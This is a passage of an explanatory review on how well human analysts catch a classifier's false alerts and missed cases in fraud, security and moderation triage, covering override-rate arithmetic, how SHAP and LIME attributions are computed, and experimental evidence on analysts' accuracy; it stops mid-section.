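# How well human analysts catch a classifier's false positives and false negatives when shown explanations

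## What does an analyst decide when reviewing a classifier's alert?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into harmful and harmless, usually by scoring each case and comparing the score with a threshold. Banks and merchants use classifiers to find fraud in card payments, companies use them to find intruders in network traffic, and online platforms use them to find harmful posts. Few organisations act on every output automatically. People review some of the cases, mainly those the classifier has flagged as harmful (the alerts), and decide which flags are right.

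Analysts often see an explanation alongside the classifier's score. One kind, a feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for how far it moved the score up or down. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for computing these numbers. A fraud analyst might see that a new delivery address raised the score while a long account history lowered it. Such explanations are meant to help analysts notice when the reasons for a score are bad and overrule the classifier when it is wrong. Much of the direct evidence on whether they do comes from experiments from 2019 to 2024. Interpreting these experiments requires distinguishing false positives, where the classifier flags a harmless case, from false negatives, where it passes a harmful one, because the reviewer's job differs considerably between the two.

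### Two alerts

Fraud and security teams use "triage" to mean the first human review of a case. The analyst dismisses the case, acts on it, or escalates it to somebody with more time.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts review card payments at a large online merchant. A random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, gives every payment a score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves the 82.1% of payments that score under 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Most of the rest go to an analyst, who sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's IP address, the browser and device, and the card's history. Suppose a payment scores 580 because somebody is sending an expensive phone to an address the account has never used. The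 buyer may be a thief or a parent sending a birthday present. The analyst can approve the payment, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the merchant the goods and a surcharge, while declining an honest buyer can lose the merchant the sale and the buyer's future business.

The network case comes from Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The researchers showed twelve analysts at one SOC six real alarms from its records. In one of the six, 15 alerts covering 2,034 logged events over four hours showed a machine inside the network probing other machines port by port, as an intruder looking for a way in would. The scan was real, but the centre's asset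 database listed the source as the organisation's own vulnerability scanner, running on schedule. All twelve analysts dismissed the alarm, and eight could correctly explain why.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners, followed by interviews with 21 at seven centres. Its title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still has to look at them. When asked what "false positive" meant, the analysts distinguished strict false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers, in which the detection rule matches what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate business reason. They attributed most of their noise to benign triggers. One customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture, and every sale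 set off an alarm for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Another team investigated a large volume of unfamiliar traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

In both kinds the classifier has flagged a harmless case, so both are false alerts, but analysts need different evidence to settle them. The interviewees described resolving alarms with knowledge of the network's layout, the customer's business and the customer's working week (one team had worried when a client went silent on a Friday, which was part of that client's weekend). Much of that knowledge is not among the detector's inputs, so an explanation that lists those inputs cannot include it. The interviewees still wanted reasons for alarms. Several complained about closed products that raise alarms without showing what they matched, and one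 said he could not have much respect for such alarms.

This study used a small convenience sample, mostly from British security firms, and recorded what analysts believe about their tools. Most of those tools relied on hand-written rules, and only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reports that 79% of security centres now use AI tools, though only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The two surveys' figures are not directly comparable, because "AI tools" is a wider category than tools based on machine learning. Software now also does some of the triage. *CORTEX* (2025) describes systems that close benign alerts and escalate critical ones by imitating analysts' past actions.

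### Four outcomes, four override rates

A classifier's output can be a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. The analyst can accept or override any of these. Here, n is the number of cases in a category, r is the rate of correct overrides and w is the rate of wrong ones.

| | The case is harmful | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (n_TP). Dismissing it is a wrongful override, at rate w_TP | False positive, or false alert (n_FP). Dismissing it is a correct override, at rate r_FP |
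| **Not flagged** | False negative, or missed case (n_FN). Flagging it is a correct override, at rate r_FN | True negative (n_TN). Flagging it is a wrongful override, at rate w_TN |

An analyst with an r_FP of 80% dismisses 80 of every 100 false alerts. The other 20 are cases of overreliance, in which the analyst follows the classifier when it is wrong. Wrongly overriding a true alert can have serious consequences. In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a detection tool caught the malware and the company's security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the centre in Minneapolis took no action.

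These rates are hard to find in the literature because many studies count analysts' wrong final decisions without separating them by what the classifier had said. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, give the accuracy, recall and false positive rate of fraud analysts' decisions, and Amarasinghe and colleagues report their accuracy figures in the same way. Those numbers matter to a merchant, but they don't show how often analysts caught the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 100 harmless payments and the analyst ends up declining 12, a false positive rate of 12%. That same rate could come from an analyst who dismissed 18 of the 30 false alerts and left everything else alone, for an r_FP of 60% and a w_TN of zero, or from one who dismissed all 30 and then declined 12 payments that the classifier had passed, for an r_FP of 100% and a w_TN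 of 17%.

A payment that scores 580 falls in the merchant's review band, where the score alone doesn't settle how to classify it. Someone has to choose a cut-off before the model can be said to have made an error on that payment.

Some designs separate the two. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) takes the cases that a medical AI got wrong and compares clinicians who saw the wrong prediction with clinicians who judged without AI. The alarm study by Moosmann and colleagues also allows the calculation, since every case in it was an alert. The twelve analysts gave 41 correct answers out of 48 on the four false alarms, so r_FP was 85% if blanks count as failures. They wrongly dismissed the two real attacks 4 times out of 24, so w_TP was 17%. The analysts had about five minutes per case and no AI assistance.

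*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, gives similar figures. It estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure keep 85–90% of true alerts and reject 70–80% of false ones, though it attributes these ranges only loosely to "operational data". The agent it tested kept 97.1% of true alerts and rejected 73.4% of false ones. Software can therefore match the human range on false alerts while missing far fewer real attacks, and any argument for human review now has to account for this.

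### When review beats the classifier alone

Without a reviewer, the number of errors is n_FP + n_FN. With one, some of those errors survive and some new ones appear. The surviving errors number (1 − r_FP)·n_FP + (1 − r_FN)·n_FN. The new ones number w_TP·n_TP + w_TN·n_TN. Subtracting the total with review from the total without it shows that review lowers the number of errors exactly when

r_FP·n_FP + r_FN·n_FN > w_TP·n_TP + w_TN·n_TN.

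To help, a reviewer must make more correct overrides than wrongful ones. The number of each depends on how often the classifier is right or wrong, as well as on the reviewer's override rates, so a reviewer who is good at spotting errors can still do harm. If a classifier is right nine times in ten, the reviewer has nine chances to overrule it wrongly for each chance to overrule it correctly.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, people judged statements while seeing a model's prediction and information about its accuracy and confidence. The better of two models was about 90% accurate, but the people who saw its predictions reached only 76%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Their wrongful overrides must have exceeded their correct ones by roughly 14 in every 100 judgments.

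Alert queues are more favorable to reviewers. One respondent to Alahmadi and colleagues' survey said that about 50 of every 200 alerts prove legitimate. At that rate, a queue of 200 has 50 true alerts and 150 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 25%. If an analyst dismisses 80% of the false alerts and 20% of the true ones, rates close to those in the alarm study, 30 false alerts and 40 true ones remain, and precision rises to 57%. The analyst has made 120 correct overrides and 10 wrongful ones, so the condition holds easily.

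The review still loses ten real cases, and a plain count treats each as no worse than a needless phone call to a customer. If errors are weighted by cost, the review is worthwhile only when a lost case costs less than twelve times as much as a false alert. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced plain accuracy with a dollar-weighted score for this reason. The analyst could also trade one error for the other by becoming more cautious. Staff at firms that sell monitoring to outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts forward many doubtful alarms for fear of missing something, which lowers both w_TP and r_FP. Psychologists call this readiness to judge a case harmful "response bias" and distinguish it from "sensitivity", the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task of this kind.

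With these rates, triage reduces errors in any queue where fewer than 80% of the alerts are true. That condition is easy to meet, but an explanation must meet a harder one. It has to raise r_FP without also raising w_TP, compared with what the same analyst would do with the score alone.

### Missed cases are a different job

Suppose the 200 alerts came from 10,000 cases, and 20 more harmful cases are among the 9,800 that the classifier did not flag. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is then 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%. The classifier is fairly good, since it flags only 1.5% of harmless cases and catches 71% of harmful ones. Three quarters of its alerts are still false because harmless cases are so numerous. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out this arithmetic for intrusion detection, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) restates his conclusion that where attacks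 are very rare, even an excellent detector produces alerts that are overwhelmingly false.

The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who searches the unflagged cases, and the effect is stronger because the classifier has already removed most of the harmful ones. If the reviewer catches half of the 20 missed cases and wrongly flags just 5% of the 9,780 harmless ones, they find 10 harmful cases and raise 489 false alerts, so only about one in fifty of the new flags is real. This happens even though the reviewer's 5% error rate on harmless cases (w_TN) is much lower than the 20% of true alerts that the analyst wrongly dismissed in the queue. Triage of the alerts alone reduces the errors in the 10,000 cases from the classifier's 170 to 60, but searching the unflagged cases as well raises them to 539.

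For that search to catch at least as many missed cases as it adds false alerts, the reviewer would have to flag no more than about one harmless case in a thousand. Otherwise, the search is justified only if catching one missed case is worth about 49 false alerts. That may be a reasonable trade for an intruder in a hospital's network, but it is a poor one for a forty-dollar payment.

In most workplaces nobody searches for missed cases, because the alert queue never shows them. The merchant's analysts, for example, do not normally see a fraudulent payment that scored 430. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) models this kind of arrangement with two thresholds. Its formula counts false negatives below the lower threshold, where cases are classified without human review, and false positives only above the upper one. It in effect assumes that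 the people reviewing the cases in between make no mistakes.

Successful attacks may account for very few of the alerts in an analyst's queue, or none. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The daily average was about 134,000 alerts in the earlier part of that period and 24,000 in the later part, when 0.01% of alerts belonged to successful attacks, 27% to failed attempts and 49% to benign triggers, with the rest unexplained. The study also drew on the centre's forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from those years, four of which network alerts could not have revealed. In a fifth, an intruder broke in through a badly configured database in November 2021 without triggering an alert. The attack's 1,101 alerts came later, when the intruder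 began using the machine to scan and attack others.

Analysts who work from a queue of alerts get little feedback on what the queue leaves out. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives. Five agreed that their tools often produce false negatives, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts would have trouble knowing how much the tools miss, though it may be little.

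Organisations can deliberately send unflagged cases to review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food-assistance programme. With a weaker AI detector, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did when ordinary review of unflagged cases continued. A weakness of the simulation is that flagged cases get no second review, so any error the first reviewer fails to correct remains.

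### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Comparing analysts who see a score and a SHAP explanation with analysts who see neither can't show whether the explanation helped, because the score alone may account for the whole difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this objection to an early and well-known test of SHAP in surgery. Five anaesthesiologists tried to predict dangerous drops in blood oxygen, either from their own knowledge or with a system that showed both a prediction and its explanation. They did better with the system, but the study didn't test them with the prediction alone.

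Adding one piece of information at a time lets a study measure the effect of each. Jesus and colleagues did this with fraud analysts in three stages. In the data-only stage, the analysts saw only the transaction. The score-only stage added the model's score, and the last stage added an explanation. Comparing the first two stages gives the effect of the score, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the explanation.

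Even a clear difference between those last two could arise because an extra panel on the screen may make people slow down and think, whatever it contains. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore added two placebo explanations that looked like the real ones. One listed random features, and the other listed features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If analysts do no better with a real explanation than with these, its content is not helping them.

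The order of conditions also matters. Both fraud studies had only three analysts, so each analyst worked through all the stages in the same order, and the effects of practice or boredom can't be separated from the effect of the information. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had enough participants to avoid this in the second of their two experiments. They split the participants into two groups and the cases into two sets. One group saw explanations only for set A, and the other only for set B. Both groups saw the score for every case. The classifier had flagged all the cases, so the design can measure r_FP and w_TP but not how often people catch missed cases.

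The participants in that study, mostly students, judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a pupil had passed mathematics. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such work human-grounded evaluation, in which people, often without expertise, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the actual task or part of it. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations by a formal measure.

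Simplified tasks are cheap to run and allow large samples, such as the 159 people in Weerts and colleagues' study. But they leave out most of what the security analysts in the interviews said they rely on, such as knowledge of the customer, the network and recent events. Some simplified tasks also test the wrong skill. In a common task called forward simulation, participants see an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. A person could do this perfectly and never notice a false alert. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict how well people used the same explanations for a real decision.

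Few studies test explanations on professional analysts. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 that had run a human study. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed work on security centres and found 55 papers with user studies, of which 14 stated that all the participants were security-centre staff. The studies that do use professionals are small. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three fraud analysts, all from one merchant, as Jesus and colleagues. Different participants therefore cannot explain any disagreement between the two experiments, but findings they share still come from only three people.

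## What can a feature attribution reveal about a wrong prediction?

To catch an error, an analyst has to use the numbers in a feature attribution to judge the case itself. The way SHAP and LIME compute those numbers limits how far that is possible.

### What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the model's score. Let F be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the model's average score when it knows only the features in S and takes the rest from background data. The Shapley value of feature j is

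φ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{j}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature j. The second is the change in the score when j is added to S. So φ_j is the average change in the score from adding j, taken over all possible orderings.

Suppose a model has two features and an average score of −2.0. The score rises to −1.0 given only that the device is new, to −1.5 given only that the transfer is large, and to +1.0 given both. The device adds 1.0 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.75. The transfer adds 0.5 when it comes first and 2.0 when it comes second, so its value is 1.25.

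In any one ordering, the changes lead step by step from the average score, called the base value or φ_0, to the score for the case. Averaging over the orderings leaves that total alone, so the contributions always add up:

f(x) = φ_0 + φ_1 + … + φ_d.

In the example, −2.0 + 1.75 + 1.25 = 1.0. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. SHAP software therefore often samples subsets or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

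LIME, which is a year older, makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the real model f, π_x weights copies by their closeness to the case x, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They describe how the score changes near the case and need not add up to the score.

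Both methods calculate an attribution from the model, the case and some reference data, without using the true answer. The attribution therefore explains the model's score, not whether the prediction is correct. If a thief and an honest customer make payments with identical recorded features, both payments get the same score and, apart from any random variation in sampling, the same attribution.

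### A false alert and a missed case

Fraud models often express the probability of fraud, p, as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because feature contributions add up on that scale. A total of s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). In the two invented payments below, the alert threshold is a total of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

| False alert | Contribution | Missed case | Contribution |
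|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −2.0 | Base value | −2.0 |
| Unusual hour | +1.5 | Known device | −0.9 |
| New device | +1.2 | Small amount | −0.6 |
| Large transfer | +0.8 | Urgent transfer | +0.5 |
| Long customer history | −0.5 | | |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **Total** | **−3.0** |
| Probability of fraud | 0.73 | Probability of fraud | 0.05 |

An analyst who knows that the first customer is travelling can discount the hour and the device, because it is mid-afternoon where the customer is and they are using a hotel computer. Without those two contributions the total is −1.7, a probability of 0.15, and the analyst can dismiss the alert. The attribution was useful because it drew the analyst's attention to the two facts that the trip explains.

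The analyst still needed to know about the trip, because a thief using a stolen password from another time zone could produce the same attribution. An analyst who only thinks the customer might be travelling would dismiss both the customer's payment and the thief's, which raises both correct overrides of false alerts (r_FP) and wrongful overrides of true ones (w_TP).

Subtracting contributions is also only an approximation when features interact. In the two-feature example, an analyst who discounts the new device by subtracting its contribution of 1.75 gets −0.75, but the model's average score without that information is −1.5. The scores differ because the Shapley value splits the joint effect of the device and the transfer between them, so part of the transfer's contribution also depends on the device.

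In the missed case, a caller posing as the bank has persuaded the customer to send money. The device really is the customer's, and the amount is small. The phone call is the decisive fact, but an attribution cannot show it if it is not among the features.

Even if an analyst disregarded both features that lowered the payment's score, the total would rise only to −1.5, a probability of 0.18. When harmful cases are rare, the base value usually lies well below the threshold, so a case is flagged only if some contributions push its score up. Doubting those contributions can be enough to clear it. In a missed case, however, disregarding the negative contributions only moves the score back towards the low base value. This payment needs more than 2.0 of positive evidence to cross the threshold from a base of −2.0, and the attribution shows only 0.5, so the analyst has to find the rest elsewhere.

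### The argument that explanations expose errors

The hope that attributions will help analysts overrule a classifier rests on several premises:

1. The attribution correctly describes what moved the score.
2. When the prediction is wrong, the fault shows up in the attribution.
3. The analyst knows enough to recognise the fault.
4. Apparent faults of this kind are less common when the prediction is right.

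If all four premises hold and errors are common enough, an analyst who overrules the classifier when the attribution shows a bad reason will correct more errors than they introduce. Analysts must also use attributions this way in practice, and only experiments with people can show whether they do. The case of the travelling customer satisfies the premises if the analyst knows about the trip. The telephone scam fails the second premise because the model weighted its inputs sensibly but lacked the relevant one.

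### Does the attribution describe the model?

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered versions of a case, some of which could not exist. A network record might combine the UDP protocol with flags that exist only in TCP, a different protocol, or contain a minimum that exceeds the maximum. The classifier's outputs for these impossible records still shape the explanation. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) introduces versions of four attribution methods that take account of such constraints and compares them with the standard versions on four datasets.

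The LIME experiments covered 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. In six of these, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. With the protocol-aware version, the average overlap between runs in those six fell from 1 to 0.575. A correlation was also used to test whether the features LIME ranked highly affected the score, and it changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. The protocol-aware version both alters the sampling and repairs invalid records, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Lower repeatability also doesn't prove that the new explanations are better, but getting the same explanation twice gives an analyst little reason to trust it.

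It is also hard to tell which attribution method to trust, because tests rank them differently. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues trained a neural network to sort alerts from an Estonian university's security centre into important and irrelevant ones. They replaced random groups of features with baseline values and checked whether the network's score changed by as much as the attributions implied. The correlation between the actual and implied changes was 0.76 for DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, 0.42 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. In a related test on neural networks by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, the standard version of SHAP scored highest, at 0.63, and DeepLIFT scored 0.51.

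Some methods fail a more basic check of whether their output depends on what the model has learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same pictures after the upper layers were randomized. SHAP and LIME were not among these methods.

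The attribution methods run the same calculation on flagged and unflagged cases, so an attribution that misrepresents how the classifier made its prediction could mislead an analyst about either. None of these tests reports separate results for false positives and false negatives.

### Right and wrong predictions side by side

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether errors in the training data show up in attributions. They trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs after flipping the labels on 10% of the training images. For a given image, they compared the attribution from a network that had learned the wrong label with one from a network that had learned the right label. On an index where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods tested, which included LIME and a version of SHAP. Someone looking at the attribution would have had trouble telling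 that the label was wrong.

This is fairly indirect evidence about alerts because the errors were in the training labels, whereas an analyst faces wrong predictions about new cases. A heat map over a photograph mostly shows which parts of the image influenced the network's prediction, and that may well be the animal whichever label the network has learned. A table of named features with plus and minus signs gives the reader more grounds for disputing a prediction.

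In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a language model to find toxic comments on news sites. On 4,000 test comments, it flagged 118 harmless ones and missed 120 toxic ones. They examined representative cases with SHAP and with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. In false positives, the attribution tended to concentrate on a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term, while in false negatives it was weak and spread over many words.

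If one word accounts for most of the score, a moderator can read the sentence and decide whether the word is an insult there. But the moderator can't tell correct flags from wrong ones by this concentration alone. Dhara and Sheth report that SHAP also assigned most of the weight to a few explicit insults when the model was right.

The scattered weights in missed comments are less useful, because correctly passed comments can look similar. In one harmless comment that the model passed with 99.7% confidence, the three words with the highest attributions were "away", "war" and "to". A moderator who treated scattered weights as a warning would reread many harmless comments. The contrast between the error types is plausible, but the researchers chose their examples by hand and did not measure how often each pattern occurs.

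### Recognising a bad reason

In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) apply this process to network traffic in a tutorial. They trained a tree-based model to detect connections made by infected machines and generated explanations for 140 connections, including 20 false positives and 20 false negatives. They discuss one of each in detail.

For the false positive, SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on two values, a connection state coded as 54 and a count of 186 bytes sent. The researchers learned almost nothing from this until they looked at the training data, where those values appeared almost exclusively in malicious traffic. The model had treated a coincidence in its dataset as a sign of infection. An analyst at a security centre who saw "state = 54" would probably have been stuck, because analysts don't normally have the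 training data open beside an alert.

The false negative was easier to question. The model leaned towards "benign" largely because the connection used port 3389, which serves Microsoft's remote desktop software. Attackers often target remote desktop servers, so anyone with security experience would find it odd to treat the port as a sign of safety. The cause was again the training data, in which mostly harmless machines used the port. Unlike in the telephone scam, the attribution here exposed the missed case, because it listed the misleading fact and a person could see that the model had counted it in the wrong direction.

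For the same false positive, LIME instead ranked the source port and start time highest and gave the connection state almost no weight. Across all 140 connections, the top three features from SHAP and LIME differed 25.5% of the time. An analyst could therefore investigate a different suspicion depending on which method the software's designers chose.

Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, are more optimistic about missed attacks. They applied LIME to attacks that their detector had wrongly called benign, and report that the explanations made it possible to identify the features that had pushed the prediction towards benign. They illustrate this with one case from each of two datasets. In both this work and the tutorial, however, the researchers had the correct labels and knew that they were looking at a missed attack. Explaining a known mistake is much easier than noticing an unknown one,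 especially among thousands of connections that the detector passed correctly. Explaining known mistakes may still be what engineers need when they repair a model after an incident.

Recognising a wrong prediction also depends on whether the attribution uses features that analysts understand. Kalakoti and colleagues asked the security centre's analysts which features decide whether an alert matters. The analysts named five, including how often the detection rule fires in a day and how much an alert resembles others. The researchers then measured what share of each method's top five features were on that list. The average was 68% for DeepLIFT, 53% for LIME, 47% for SHAP and 34% for integrated gradients. They describe these results as strong alignment, although on average more than half of SHAP's top five features were not on the analysts' list.

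This kind of alignment could make alerts quicker to read, but it is poor evidence that explanations expose errors. The classifier produced only 14 false alerts and one missed case in 4,000 test alerts, so the averages come almost entirely from correct predictions. To help an analyst spot errors, the overlap would have to be noticeably lower when the classifier is wrong. If it is just as high on a false alert, the explanation will make the mistake look justified.

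### Bad reasons for correct predictions

The premise that bad reasons accompany bad predictions may be the weakest, and the network tutorial shows why. Nadeem and colleagues found that their model relied heavily on a connection's start time. The model gave one harmless connection a 65% probability of being malicious. When the researchers moved its start time back four weeks and changed nothing else, the model gave it a 94% probability of being benign. An analyst who saw the start time at the top of an attribution would have good grounds to dismiss the alert, because a calendar date is a bad reason to suspect a machine.

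But the model also used the date to detect real attacks. When the researchers removed the start time and another unsuitable feature, the source port, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on malicious and on benign traffic) fell from 86.4% to 74.4%, so these absurd reasons had been producing many correct answers on that dataset. An analyst who dismissed every alert that relied on the date would have dismissed real attacks along with the false alerts. The researchers sensibly retrained the model instead, a decision that affects the whole system and requires seeing the pattern across many cases.

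Equally accurate models can also have different feature attributions for the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a linear model (logistic regression) on 24 datasets, then compared the SHAP values of each pair of models on cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5. In 76.8%, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. Tree-based models agreed more closely with each other (an average correlation of 0.68) than with the linear model (0.42).

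The cause is partly mathematical. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by how far its value is above or below average, regardless of the other features' values. A tree-based model can learn that a new device matters mostly when the transfer is large, and its SHAP values then reflect that combination. The SHAP values may be accurate for both models.

This is still a serious problem for an analyst, because two models can make the same prediction for reasons that look more sensible in one than in the other. On census data about income, similar to the task that Weerts and colleagues gave their participants, the tree-based model XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Suppose both models wrongly predict a high income for the same person. A reviewer who considers sex a bad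 reason will overrule logistic regression but accept the same mistake from XGBoost. If both predictions are right, that reviewer will wrongly overrule logistic regression. The study comparing the models does not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so it does not show whether disagreement between models is a warning of error.

Retraining a model can also change which features rank highest. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the random seed changed, a decision tree's top features stayed the same on one dataset but shifted considerably on another. The paper concludes that feature-based explanations have no tangible use in security practice. That goes further than the evidence, since the study tested no analysts, but the results are a fair reason not to read much into the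 exact order of a feature list.

Attributions have the best technical record on faults that affect a whole model. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so thoroughly that, when shown an empty scene, it named the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. The attributions highlighted the background, which gave a person checking the model a visible clue that something was wrong.

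The researchers then tested whether people would use such clues. They asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attributions from one of three gradient-based methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale. A sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 under the three methods. A model trained on random labels received 1, 2 and 1, but participants overwhelmingly said they rejected it because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they hardly used the attributions.

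For the model that had learned backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the attribution had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, and some recommended the model anyway. Because participants rated whole models, the experiment gives no rate of correct overrides. It also used neither SHAP nor LIME. Participants had an advantage that analysts lack, since anyone who knows dogs can recognize a wrong breed label, while a fraudulent payment may look much like an honest one. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely so heavily on the predicted labels in a task they knew nothing about.

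## Can people tell false alerts from true ones, with and without explanations?

How much an explanation could help depends partly on how well analysts do without one. Analysts who are close to guessing could gain a lot from an informative list of features, while those who already dismiss nearly every false alert have little to gain.

### Professionals working unaided

The twelve security analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested had good conditions for telling false alarms from true ones, because the alarms came from their own network and they could use their own logs and asset database. They were right in 60 of 72 judgments. They would have been right in 48 if they had dismissed every alarm, because the researchers counted four of the six cases as false.

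| Case | Researchers' label | Right decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic allowed by a firewall rule | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False | 9 | 2 |
| Retransmissions from a Wi-Fi device | False | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | True | 10 | 4 |

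Three of the twelve failures were blank answers. Excluding them raises accuracy from 41 of 48 (85%) to 41 of 46 (89%) on false alerts, and from 19 of 24 (79%) to 19 of 23 (83%) on true ones.

These figures depend heavily on one label that is in doubt. The researchers list the Windows checks as a trivial false positive in their main table, but in a footnote they write that the machine should never have produced this traffic, and they call it "a true alarm". If the footnote is correct, the nine analysts who dismissed the case missed a real problem and the other three were right. The total correct then falls to 54 of 72. Accuracy on false alerts barely changes, at 32 of 36, but accuracy on true ones drops to 22 of 36, and the rate of wrongful dismissals (w_TP) rises from 17% to 36%. The study can't estimate this rate precisely from six cases at a single centre. The alarms also came from the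 centre's standard detection rules, so the analysts were not checking a trained model's output.

The researchers also asked for a written reason each time and accepted only 22 of the 72. (Their per-case results add up to 23.) On the developer traffic, eleven analysts decided correctly, but only one gave a valid reason. Moosmann and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts work largely by intuition and experience. That is plausible, but the marking was strict. The one accepted reason was "developer test", which one of the three markers initially rejected as too vague. "Download Ubuntu" was not accepted. The researchers also acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but put it badly. The analysts therefore probably understood what they were looking at in more than 22 cases.

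The display seems to have room for improvement. Many analysts complained of missing information, yet nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or the asset database. The three strongest participants checked several log fields and compared them with the asset records. One of the weakest finished in 18 of the 30 minutes and justified a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK". A tool that highlighted the relevant field might have helped that person, if it could identify that field.

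Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 experiment by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts each judged ten alerts and got 36 of the 40 judgments right. Three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved attention. The analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert, partly because they had to think aloud. Some kinds of alert are harder than others for software too. The agent in *SIR-Bench* rejected 73% of false alerts overall but only 61% of those about brute-force attacks, in which someone repeatedly guesses passwords.

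Professionals did much worse in a larger trial. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 paid external security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The 52 in the control group had no AI assistance. They recognised 82% of the malicious emails, close to the rate in the alarm study, but cleared only 65% of the ordinary harmless ones.

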